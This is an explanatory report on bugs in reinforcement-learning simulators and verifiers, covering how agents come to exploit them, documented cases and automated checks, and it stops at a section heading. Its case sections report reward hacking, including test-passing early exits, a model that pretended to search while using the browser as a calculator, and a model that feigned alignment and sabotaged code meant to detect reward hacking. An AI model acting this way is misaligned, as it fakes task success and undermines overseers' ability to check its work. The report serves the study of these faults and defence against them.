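# Automatically finding and fixing simulator bugs that mislead agent training

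## What training simulators are and what counts as a bug

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, gets a score for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. This takes a great many trials, which would be slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous on a real robot or a live computer system. Most agents therefore train in a simulator (many researchers say "environment"), a program that takes an action and computes what happens next.

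Simulators, like all large programs, contain bugs. An agent cannot tell a bug from a fact about the world, so it may learn behaviour that works only because of the bug. Researchers have built automatic methods to find and fix these bugs. Understanding the methods requires knowing what information a simulator and an agent exchange, and what it means for a simulator to be wrong.

### The training loop

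The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes training as a loop. The simulator sends an observation, which is what the agent can see of the current situation. The policy, the agent's learned rule for choosing actions, picks an action. The simulator then computes the next observation and a number called the reward, and the loop repeats. It stops when the episode ends, for instance because the robot has fallen or time has run out. A rollout is the record of one complete episode. The training program uses many rollouts to adjust the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

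Training aims to maximize the return, a sum of all the rewards that follow an action, not just the next one. Distant rewards count for less: the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for a little over a third of its value. An error in the simulator can therefore change how the agent values actions taken long before the error occurs.

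The agent learns only from observations and rewards, both of which the simulator produces. No one tells it what the correct action would have been, and nothing in the training loop compares the simulator with anything outside it.

### Four kinds of simulator

The oldest kind here is the physics engine, which computes how bodies move and collide. In a standard exercise, Google DeepMind's MuJoCo engine simulates a four-legged robot 75 cm tall. *Ant*, a documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the widely used Gymnasium library of training environments, specifies the exercise's inputs, outputs and reward. The policy receives 105 numbers that describe the positions and speeds of the body parts and the outside forces on them. It returns eight numbers, one torque per joint. The reward is one point for being "healthy", which mainly means keeping the torso between 0.2 and 1.0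 metres off the ground, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus half the sum of the squared torques, minus a small penalty for hard contacts. A robot that advances 5 cm in the 0.05 seconds between two actions, with every torque at 0.5, receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 point before the contact penalty.

Games are the second kind of simulator. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, shows its state as text and takes typed commands. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising agents, explains that agents manage this so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for it alone, so researchers usually reward the game score instead.

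A software task looks less like a simulator but follows the same loop. The agent reads a request, edits code, runs commands and sees their output. A verifier, typically a set of tests, then scores the result. A very small task might ask for a function that recognises leap years, which is the running example in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of automated testing (Mughal and Bilal, 2026). The verifier would check that the function accepts 2024 and 2000 and rejects 1900, since years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

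A world model is a simulator whose rules are learned rather than written by hand. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one in 2018 on the shooting game Doom. One neural network compressed each frame into a short code, and a second learned to predict the next code. A small controller then learned to play entirely from those predictions, without using the real game.

### Bug, modelling error or bad reward

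People often use "bug" for three different faults. Strictly, a simulator bug is behavior that the simulator's designers did not intend. The Farama Foundation's release announcement, *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, lists several in environments that hundreds of papers had relied on. In one of them, a walking robot unintentionally had a friction coefficient of 0.9 under its right foot and 1.9 under its left.

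The same announcement concedes something else: the robot models date from about 2012 and are not realistic by the standard of actual robots. This is a modelling error. The engine computes what the model file describes, and the description does not match real machines. Engineers separate the two faults by separating two checks. Verification, in the wording of NAFEMS's *verification and validation*, asks "did we solve the equations right?" and validation asks "did we solve the right equations?" (NAFEMS is an association for engineering simulation.)

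A simulator can have neither fault and still be used with a badly chosen reward. The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course, and an agent rewarded with the game score found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers as saying that the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race. The game worked as designed, but the researchers had chosen the wrong reward.

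It is important to distinguish bugs, modelling errors and bad rewards because each needs a different repair. Fixing a bug means changing code, fixing a modelling error means measuring the real system, and fixing a bad reward means rethinking the goal. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly argues that one has to identify the kind of gap between simulated and real robots before changing anything.

In practice, it can be hard to separate environment flaws from reward problems, partly because the category sometimes depends on how the designers fix the bug. In a set of battle tasks built on the game StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in player then took over and fought well. Dharna and colleagues classify this as an environment flaw because the designers changed the boundary so that the hand-over no longer happened. They add that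 the same behaviour would count as a reward problem if the designers had instead subtracted points for leaving the area.

Developers also seldom record what they intended. In a hide-and-seek world built on MuJoCo, agents learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the floor, because their movement rule let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the simulator. But the rule ran as written, so one could equally call it a modelling error, because it approximates walking too crudely.

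The categories also fit some simulators better than others. NetHack imitates no real system, so an agent meant only to play NetHack can hardly suffer from a modelling error in it. By contrast, Ha and Schmidhuber's agent trained in a world model of Doom, where it found movements that made fireballs fade away before they formed. No designer had decided how the model's fireballs should behave, and no line of code was faulty, so the behaviour could be called a bug only because it differed from real Doom.

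### Where bugs sit

Bugs are common in simulation code. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) sorted 885 bugs in robot software. Of these, 657 concerned the robots' core mechanisms of perception, interaction, control and simulation, and simulation was the largest group, with 230. Sorting these bugs further by the part of the simulator they affect helps, because bugs in different parts have different symptoms and need different checks.

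Some bugs are in the simulator's equations and constants. Examples are the unequal feet and a fault that Bista lists as common, in which the simulator applies its movement update twice per step. Other bugs are in the software that runs the equations. *PHYFU* (2023), a study that tested physics engines with generated inputs, traced one failure to the compiler of the Taichi engine. Taichi computed the motion correctly but got the gradients wrong. Gradients measure how the outcome would change if an input changed slightly, and some training methods learn directly from them. For those methods, the engine was broken even though every trajectory looked right.

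Even when a simulator's equations are correct, its numerical integration and contact handling can still produce wrong motion. An engine advances time in small steps, which last 0.01 seconds for the four-legged robot. A ball flying at 20 metres per second moves 20 cm in each step, so an engine that checks for overlaps only at the end of a step can let it pass through a 10 cm wall without registering a hit. Contact is hard to compute even at low speed. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the usual shortcuts, such as treating a touching surface as a single point or as a spring with a damper, and lists the choice of integration method as one reason simulated and real robots behave differently. Bugs and modelling errors are especially hard to tell apart here because every engine approximates, and someone must decide how much error is acceptable.

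A simulator's internal state can also be right while the observation it gives the agent is stale, wrongly scaled or in the wrong order. Until version 5, the Ant environment reported the robot's position one physics step late in the extra information it returns with each observation. Bista warns of the opposite timing fault, where an observation contains data from the future, which produces suspiciously good agents. Rendering can also be wrong. In Minecraft, a player who clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment sees the item appear in the inventory without having made it.

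Resets and episode ends cause trouble out of proportion to the amount of code involved. In AntMaze, where the four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, one setting moved the goal to a new place as soon as the robot arrived. According to Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*, the simulator moved the goal first and computed the reward afterwards, so the robot never received anything for arriving. Faults in the end signal are subtler. Many training programs estimate the worth of a step as

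r + γ(1 − d)V,

where V is the estimated value of the next situation and d is 1 if the episode has truly ended and 0 otherwise. When a robot falls, d should be 1, because no more reward can follow. When a walking robot merely reaches the limit of 1,000 steps, d should be 0, because it could have gone on earning. A simulator that reports the first case as the second credits fallen robots with a future they do not have.

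Reward code and verifiers can be wrong even when the designers chose the reward well. The formula for one MuJoCo robot included a penalty for hard contacts, but the code always computed it as 0. Other environments gave the point for being healthy on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy; Farama Foundation reports that agents learned faster after the correction. In software tasks, the usual fault is a check that is missing or too strict. If the leap-year verifier did not test 1900, a function that only checked divisibility by four would pass. One could call this a bug or a bad reward, but "bug" seems the better word because the request states the rule in full.

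The last location is the link between the simulator and the training program, which often run as separate programs or on separate machines. Values can change on the way even when both sides are correct. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) lists cases from well-known libraries. PettingZoo 1.22 turned certain continuous actions into whole numbers, so a command of 0.7 could not arrive unchanged. Tianshou 0.4.2 dropped rewards that an agent earned while its opponent was moving. In one mode, Gymnasium 1.3 left the first reward of almost every episode out of its log, which misled the researcher reading the log but did not mislead the agent.

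### The test oracle problem

None of the faults in Gou and Lu's list raised an error message, which is typical. A robot with one slippery foot keeps walking, and the simulator keeps producing numbers of the right type in the right range. Bista writes that timing mistakes in the training signal "often do not crash; they only degrade learning". *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that existing tests for this kind of software look mostly for crashes, whereas physics failures tend to appear as subtle departures from expected motion. A rising learning curve doesn't rule out a bug either. When Gou and Lu planted faults in the link on four simulated control tasks, checking that reward improved by a minimum amount caught at most one faulty run in ten, unless every value of the affected kind was wrong.

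A checker therefore needs some independent way to tell what the right output would be. Software engineers call this a test oracle, and the difficulty of getting one the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of a system's inputs and outputs and returns true or false, though it may give no answer for some records. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, as a hypothetical perfect oracle would judge it, so an unsound oracle misses bugs. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so an incomplete oracle raises false alarms.

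In general, no oracle (a test of whether a simulator behaves correctly) can catch every bug and also pass every correct simulator. For example, a frictionless pendulum's total energy should stay constant, so an oracle can check whether it does. A simulator that sets gravity at half its true strength passes this check, because energy stays constant there too. A correct simulator may fail if the check allows no margin for rounding.

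Checkers for training simulators draw on five main sources of authority, and they differ in which faults they can reveal:

- Physical laws supply relations that must hold at every step, whatever the scene, and they need no second program and no laboratory.
- A second implementation of the same system gives an output to compare with, and Mughal and Bilal stress that its worth depends on how independently its authors worked, since two programs with a common ancestor may share the same mistake.
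- A reference solution, a known correct answer to a software task, shows at once that a verifier is broken if the verifier rejects it.
- Real measurements come from sending the same commands to the simulator and to the hardware and comparing the responses, and they are the most direct way to expose a modelling error.
- A model's judgement, such as that of a language model shown a video or a piece of code, is available almost everywhere, including where the other four are not.

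Whether testers compare a simulator with a trusted reference often depends on how much computation the reference needs. For learned simulators of fluid flow, a trusted conventional solver usually exists, but *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) notes that running it for every test case may take too much computation. Testers then check relations between two runs of the same simulator instead. For example, if they rotate a whole scene by 90 degrees, including gravity, the resulting motion should also rotate by 90 degrees, and they can check this without knowing the correct motion.

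The model's judgement is the source that has spread fastest and is hardest to defend. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model wrote the oracle or acted as one. In just over half, the verdict rested on no written specification. Such oracles can be used on code that has no specification, but their verdicts are hard to check. When the model relies only on what it learned in training, there is no document, measurement or second program to check its answer against. Mughal and Bilal also found that researchers mostly grade these oracles by how closely they resemble a known oracle, and less often by planting faults and counting how many the oracle catches.

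## How a bug turns into learned behaviour

An agent tries actions partly at random, so a rollout can trigger a bug by accident. If that rollout scores better than the agent's other attempts, the agent learns the behaviour that triggered the bug. A short calculation shows how strongly one widely used training method for language-model agents responds to a single such accident.

### The advantage calculation

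In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the agent attempts the same task several times and the training program compares the attempts with one another. Each rollout in the group gets a number called its advantage:

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the rollout's reward, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training then changes the policy so that the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and the actions in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely. The larger the advantage, the larger the change.

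Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a programming task that is too hard for it. Seven fail the tests and get a reward of 0. The eighth does not solve the task either, but its code happens to end the test program early with a success signal, which the verifier counts as a pass, so it gets a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The exploit's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.6, and each failed attempt's is about −0.38.

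The formula doesn't account for how a rollout earned its reward. Standard GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the update favours everything in the eighth attempt, including its comments and variable names. The early exit stands out only over many groups, because the successful rollouts share it.

### Why rare exploits grow, and where

If a fraction p of the group passes, each pass has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure has −√(p/(1 − p)). For a group of eight:

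| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer a success is, the more strongly training reinforces it. This helps when the success is genuine, since a lone correct solution to a hard problem is worth learning from, but a rare success that exploits a simulator bug is reinforced just as strongly.

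Take a task that the agent never solves honestly, with an exploit that turns up in 1% of rollouts. About one group in thirteen will contain the exploit. In the other groups every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing. All the learning that this task produces is therefore learning towards the exploit. Once the exploit's frequency has reached 10%, it appears in 57% of groups, and at 30% it appears in 94%. When seven rollouts in eight use it, the one that still makes an honest attempt and fails gets −2.65. (One kind of repair during training works by reversing the sign of the exploit's advantage.)

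An easier task gives some protection. If the agent solves it honestly in four of eight attempts and exploits the bug in one, all five passes get an advantage of +0.77, so four fifths of the positive reinforcement goes to honest solutions. If it solves the task honestly seven times and exploits the bug once, all eight rewards are equal and the exploit is not reinforced.

However, difficulty does no harm without a loophole. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured both on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Zhang trained small language models with GRPO, using groups of eight programs, and checked the rewarded programs against a much larger set of tests. In 12 to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, depending on the model, every passing program failed the larger set, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that probably should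 not have had it. The rate at which a task's tests let through such programs before training predicted where they would collect during training, and the task's difficulty added almost nothing to the prediction. On tasks where every pass in the check before training was false, only 15% of the groups with mixed rewards contained a genuine solution to compete with the false ones, compared with 99% on tasks with no known leak.

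A bug also differs from random noise in the reward because it repeats the same error. For example, a faulty test accepts the same wrong program every time. Random errors average out over many rollouts, which is why they did little harm in experiments by Plesner and colleagues, cited by Zhang, that flipped up to 15% of pass and fail signals.

Whether an agent learns an exploit can depend on whether it already reaches the later rewards that the exploit would make it lose. The Minecraft glitch from Section 1 makes an item appear in the inventory without the player having made it. The reward function counted such items, and an agent that OpenAI had pretrained on videos of human play learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way. It then had no usable table, so it could not make a pickaxe or earn any of the rewards that depend on one. A version pretrained only on the first minutes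 of human games, when players make tables and simple tools properly, did not have this problem. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent often reaches the later rewards, the glitch no longer increases its total reward, because using it means giving them up.

### Documented cases

Learned exploits are much older than GRPO. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, about creatures built from simulated blocks. A program scored each creature on how well it swam or walked, kept the best and copied them with random changes. Sims warned that evolution would inevitably find and exploit any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, even a rounding error. Tall creatures could also reach a high speed in the walking test by falling over. Sims fixed this by letting every creature collapse, with friction and muscles switched off, before the measurement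 began. This report would class the energy leaks as simulator bugs and the falling as the result of a bad reward, which Sims fixed without changing the simulated laws of motion.

In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter trained agents on Atari games with a related method, which tries many random variations of a policy and moves towards those that score best. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour. One agent finished the first level and then hopped about in what looked like a random pattern. Instead of the game moving on to the second level, the cubes began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million points, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Another agent learned a trick that relied on the scoring rules and needed no bug. It kept luring an enemy into following it off the edge, which lost the agent a life but earned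 enough points for killing the enemy to gain a new one.

The researchers were comparing training methods on a standard set of games, and they reported the bug without fixing it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article, that exploits hardly matter for that purpose. If an Atari game tests whether an algorithm can find high scores, an algorithm that finds a loophole passes. Exploits become a problem when someone wants the agent to do the task itself.

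In their 2020 hide-and-seek experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI put two teams of agents in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls, hoping the teams would invent strategies against each other. They did, but Dharna and colleagues also record several exploits. In the first version, the playground had no edge. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers put walls around the playground and added a penalty for going outside it.

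The agents then found faults in the physics. Hiders exploited the way the engine handles contact by pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers used the box surfing described in Section 1 to reach the hiders' shelter. Baker's team wrote that "agents find a way to exploit the environment you build". Surfing lost its advantage when the hiders eventually learned to lock every box in place before the seekers could get to it. Competition between agents can thus neutralise an exploit without anyone repairing the simulator, though the hiders were then spending effort on a defence that no real game of hide-and-seek would need.

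Scores alone don't show that an agent has learned to exploit a bug. The StarCraft II agents described in Section 1 ran out of their area of control so that the game's own player would fight for them. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team took the rising rewards for progress until it looked at how the agents were playing.

Long use is also poor evidence that an environment is free of exploitable bugs. One task in the NetHack training environment asks the agent to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon. In 2024, Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with extra rewards for whatever a language model considered progress in the game. The agent succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of attempts, but without leaving the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate, so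 that every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance. The environment identified the Oracle by appearance, so the agent completed the task when a nearby monster came to look like the Oracle. Earlier methods had never found this loophole, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored the game better. If so, an environment can be safe for weak agents and unsafe for strong ones without any change to its code.

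### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

The same thing has happened in a product. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, which OpenAI's researchers call "calculator hacking". OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes this as reward hacking and reports that its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour tracked across four models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the model "learned to invoke search superficially".

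Training could teach this behaviour if the reward counts calls to the browser without checking what they fetched. A pointless call then earns as much as a useful one and takes less work, and typing a sum into a search box is about the easiest call an agent can make.

The behaviour continued after GPT-5.1. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. The later models may have learned it from the same fault or from training data that earlier models had produced, and the rates alone don't show which. Either way, its persistence is a reason to keep measuring a learned exploit after the model that first showed it has been replaced.

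Williams and colleagues tested a way to catch such behaviour before release. They took the openings of real conversations, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to look for misconduct. A retrospective test on GPT-5.1 showed that the method would have revealed calculator hacking before users encountered it. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, about 21 times too low. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between their replay system, which is itself a simulator, and the real product.

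### Whether the harm spreads

An agent that surfs on boxes is useless at hide-and-seek but does no harm elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a case at Anthropic where the effects went much further. The researchers told a pretrained language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or through further training on synthetic documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because they could be exploited. One way to cheat was the early exit used in the calculation above.

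The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also feigned agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals, although no reward had encouraged these behaviours. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

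IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports a more modest kind of spread. A team led by Pin-Yu Chen built four training games with deliberate loopholes. In one, the model graded its own answers under occasional audits, and when audits were rare it learned to call every answer correct. In another, it could edit the field that held its score. In several of the games, models found the exploit by chance and used it more and more after being rewarded. Models that had learned one exploit also tended to find others faster, and "student" models cheated more after training on a cheating model's output. Both teams made sure there was something to exploit, so their results show what a loophole can lead to but don't measure how often that happens.

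Zhang's MBPP experiment instead studied loopholes that nobody had planted. It compared two sets of training runs that differed only in the tests that determined the reward. One set used MBPP's original tests, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task from MBPP+. In the main experiment, both sets trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five runs per set. Before starting, Zhang publicly registered the question of whether the runs with the original, weaker tests would finish at least 1.5 percentage points behind on 292 tasks that neither set had trained on.

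They did not. The gap was 0.20 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The weaker tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training but had no detectable effect on ability in either direction. Rewarded programs did use the loopholes. On the training tasks that Zhang had marked as leaky beforehand, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these false passes and judged nearly half to be genuinely wrong programs. The rest failed for other reasons, such as time limits or mistakes in the extra tests.

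The share of false passes did not grow measurably, even when training continued to 800 steps, although the advantage calculation suggests that they should have multiplied. Zhang's explanation is that training selected errors the models were already making and did not teach new ones. Untrained copies of the models produced most of the same wrong outputs. The wrong programs also had little in common. All 55 programs in the largest recurring group of errors were different.

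That last detail probably matters most, because an early exit works unchanged on every task with the same flaw, so each success reinforces the same few lines of code. A nearly correct program that gets one unusual input wrong is specific to its exercise, and reinforcing it teaches almost nothing that carries over to others. Correct programs that pass alongside it get exactly the same advantage. On this reading, the calculation correctly gives how strongly each success is reinforced, but an exploit takes over only if that reinforcement builds a reusable habit. Zhang did not plant a reusable exploit for comparison, so the experiment does not test this explanation directly.

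The difference may also explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues saw such wide effects. Their model had reason to recognise what it was doing as cheating, whereas Zhang notes that the false passes on MBPP read as honest attempts. One of Anthropic's results is consistent with this explanation. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still exploited them, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared.

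The 0.20-point difference does not show that weak tests are harmless in general. Zhang's models were small, and with five runs per side the experiment could not reliably detect gaps below 1.5 points. Weaker tests may also have done some local damage, since the runs that used them scored 1.6 points lower on unseen tasks with leaky tests. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference, and it did not clearly recur in two other models. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false passes, unlike random ones, sometimes made training collapse.

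The wrong programs in larger agents' training data are not always honest mistakes, either. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined rollouts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. The agent's developers had kept each rollout because its code passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 rollouts whose code differed from the reference solution, and language-model reviewers judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. One wrong fix checked for the exact path that appeared in the test and skipped it. Another recognised the random numbers that the test would generate and returned answers from a table. A third removed security checks from a login service. Rajan did not measure what the agent learned from these examples, but the first two are much closer to the early exit than to an honest mistake.

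### Whether the bug is the real fault

In a DeepMind article, Krakovna and colleagues argue that a simulator bug merely exposes an underlying problem, "a failure of abstraction". They are answering an obvious objection to research on simulator bugs, which is that the real world has none. In their example, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The designers had assumed something false about the simulator's physics, probably without noticing that they were assuming anything. A designer of a real traffic system might likewise assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a capable enough agent might find one.

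Exploits also occur where there is no simulator, as this explanation predicts. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, on real hardware. They deliberately left out the capacitors that normally set the rhythm. One circuit got a nearly perfect score without oscillating stably. As Dharna and colleagues recount, it had become a radio receiver, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds that the scoring program sampled. The physics was real, so the error lay in assuming that the circuit would have to make its own signal.

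We can also expect agents to find another exploit after someone fixes the first, because each fix corrects only one assumption. The hide-and-seek agents moved on to exploiting the ramps and boxes after the researchers fenced in the playground. In StarCraft II, agents earned points for damaging enemies whose shields grow back, so they let the shields recover and damaged them again. After the designers stopped this, the agents began running off the field.

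Repairs still help. The fence stopped the running away, and Zhang's larger test suite removed most of the false rewards on leaky tasks. A repair makes the program enforce a rule that the designers had assumed without stating. But fixing the known bugs doesn't show that an environment is sound.

The label "wrong assumption" is less helpful for deciding what to repair, because it covers simulator bugs, modelling errors and bad rewards, which need different work. It also matters whether the real system has the same flaw. A robot that has learned to slide on faulty physics will fail on a real floor. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay on reinforcement learning outside the laboratory, points out that this protection disappears in digital settings, where the agent can be trained in the same environment it will work in. An exploit learned there can keep working after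 release.

For such systems, correcting only the simulator can make matters worse. Suppose the real routing software in the DeepMind example has a security hole and the simulator accurately reproduces it. If the developers close the hole only in the simulator, they introduce a modelling error. The agent will stop using the hole in training and no test will show a problem, but the hole will still be there when the agent is deployed. The developers need to fix the routing software itself, or keep the hole in the simulator and stop rewarding its use.

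The argument also applies to automatic bug-finding, because a checker can test only what someone has thought to write down or measure. A check for conservation of energy would catch one of Sims's creatures if it gained speed from a rounding error, but it would have missed the radio, which broke no physical law.

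## Checking the records that pass between simulator and learner

Developers can test a lot about a simulator before training anything on it. The simplest tests need only a few lines of code and no knowledge of physics, but each catches a narrow range of faults.

### Interface checkers and assertions

Gymnasium includes a function, check_env, that its developers recommend running on every new environment. It resets the environment, takes a few random actions and checks the values the environment returns. Each observation must have the declared shape and lie within the declared range. Unless the environment is meant to be random, two resets with the same seed must give the same observation, and the same first action must then produce the same observation, reward and end signals.

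One of the tests catches a fault that would otherwise appear only during training. Some environments save time by writing every observation into the same block of memory. A training program that stores a hundred of these observations without copying them has a hundred references to the latest one. The test raises an error if two calls return data that share an object.

None of these tests checks whether a value is correct. In June 2025 Gymnasium's developers added a rainy-weather option to Taxi, one of the library's own environments. It did not behave as documented, and they corrected it ten months later, according to the release notes of Gymnasium (2026). An interface checker cannot find such a fault, because it does not compare the environment's behavior with the documentation, and a wrong move by the taxi can still be legal and repeatable.

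Gymnasium also runs a lighter checker automatically whenever a program creates a single environment. According to Gymnasium's source code, this checker inspects only the first reset, the first step and the first rendered frame, so malformed data that begins at the second step goes undetected. For tasks with a target to reach, the checker in Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of training algorithms, also recomputes the reward from the target and the position reached, and requires it to match the reward the environment returned (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.env_checker*). Both rewards come from the environment's own formula, so the check misses mistakes in that formula.

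An assertion is a condition that a program tests while it runs, and it can cover every step of training. A wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 looks for infinite values and for "not a number", the result of operations such as dividing zero by zero. By default it prints a warning and lets training continue. Developers can write more demanding assertions if they know what to require. For instance, the MuJoCo robot whose contact penalty was always 0 would have failed a test that the penalty is sometimes above 0 when the robot hits the ground hard. (Assertions based on the laws of motion are the subject of the next section.)

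*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that watches for signs of faults throughout training, such as an agent repeating one action or episodes ending too early. In the researchers' test on 11 broken programs from the question site Stack Overflow, RLExplorer diagnosed the fault in 83% of cases. This is little evidence that it can find simulator bugs, because most of its checks concern the learning algorithm and the neural network. It checks the environment's output for infinite values and "not a number" values.

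### Scripted policies

A scripted policy follows a fixed rule and needs no training, so developers can often predict roughly what it should score. Bista recommends trying several, including policies that act at random, do nothing, take the best immediate reward or are deliberately bad. If the bad policy beats a sensible one, either the simulator or the reward is wrong. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which reports on faults in a large set of training environments, requires constant, empty and do-nothing policies to score about zero.

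*World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) examines 600 tasks in which an agent reads a patient's record and places a medical order if a rule requires one. A script that finished immediately, without opening the record, passed 41.7% of them. When the researchers trained a language model on these tasks with GRPO, it learned within 200 steps to do nothing, and it passed none of the tasks that needed an order.

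Each task was sound on its own, since many patients need no treatment, but too many tasks required no action. In four task types, doing nothing was correct for 70 to 97% of the patients. The researchers limited the no-action cases to at most the number of action cases in each type, which left 508 tasks and cut the score for always doing nothing to 8.9%. Because the reward gave partial credit for a well-formed order, an agent could also have gained by always ordering something, so they subtracted 0.15 points for an unnecessary order. Training on the corrected tasks raised the model's score only from 16.6% to 18.2%, mainly because the model never succeeded at about half the task types and so had no successes to learn from in those types.

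A score above zero for an agent that does nothing isn't always a bug. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty record passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, because the right outcome in those five is an unchanged database. It also tested a simple kind of known-bad policy by replaying a successful record with one database entry altered, and the score correctly fell from 1 to 0.

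Developers can choose the bad policies more systematically. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes a program that builds environments and keeps each one only if its verifier rejects the untouched starting state and accepts the reference solution. The program also creates incomplete versions of the reference solution by deleting steps. Every check for a required change must fail on at least one of these versions, which removes checks that test nothing.

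The results also depend on how bad the policies are. In *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of environments based on Indian office work, agents that read nothing solved at most 2 of 50 payment tasks. On the public set of tax tasks, however, an agent that read everything but made two deliberate mistakes still scored 80%. Testing only agents that read nothing would have missed this weakness.

Scripted policies find faults that simple behaviour triggers, but they would probably have missed the NetHack loophole in Section 2, which depended on eating a particular mold.

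### How a step ledger works

The checks so far cover the simulator itself. To study its link to the training program, Gou and Lu built PlugRL, a system that sends everything between the two through a written protocol. PlugRL rejects malformed messages, such as one with a missing reward, and stops the run. Correctly formed messages with wrong content are harder to catch, so the researchers use what they call a step ledger to find them.

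The ledger consists of two records. At every step, a wrapper around each environment logs the observation the environment gave, the action it received and everything it returned. Similar code on the training side logs what the training program received and which action it sent. Another program then compares the two records step by step.

Take the PettingZoo fault from Section 1, in which an action of 0.7 arrives as a whole number. With made-up values for the rest, the two records of that step would look like this:

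| | Training program's record | Environment's record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation before the action | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Action | 0.7 | 0 |
| Reward | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Next observation | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Only the action differs, so the fault must lie on the path from the training program to the environment. The reward and next observation agree because the environment computed them from the action it received, and they reached the training program unchanged. Comparing the whole run with a correct one would be much less informative, since one wrong action can change every observation after it. The ledger doesn't require a correct run because the two records are checked against each other.

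### The fault-injection experiment

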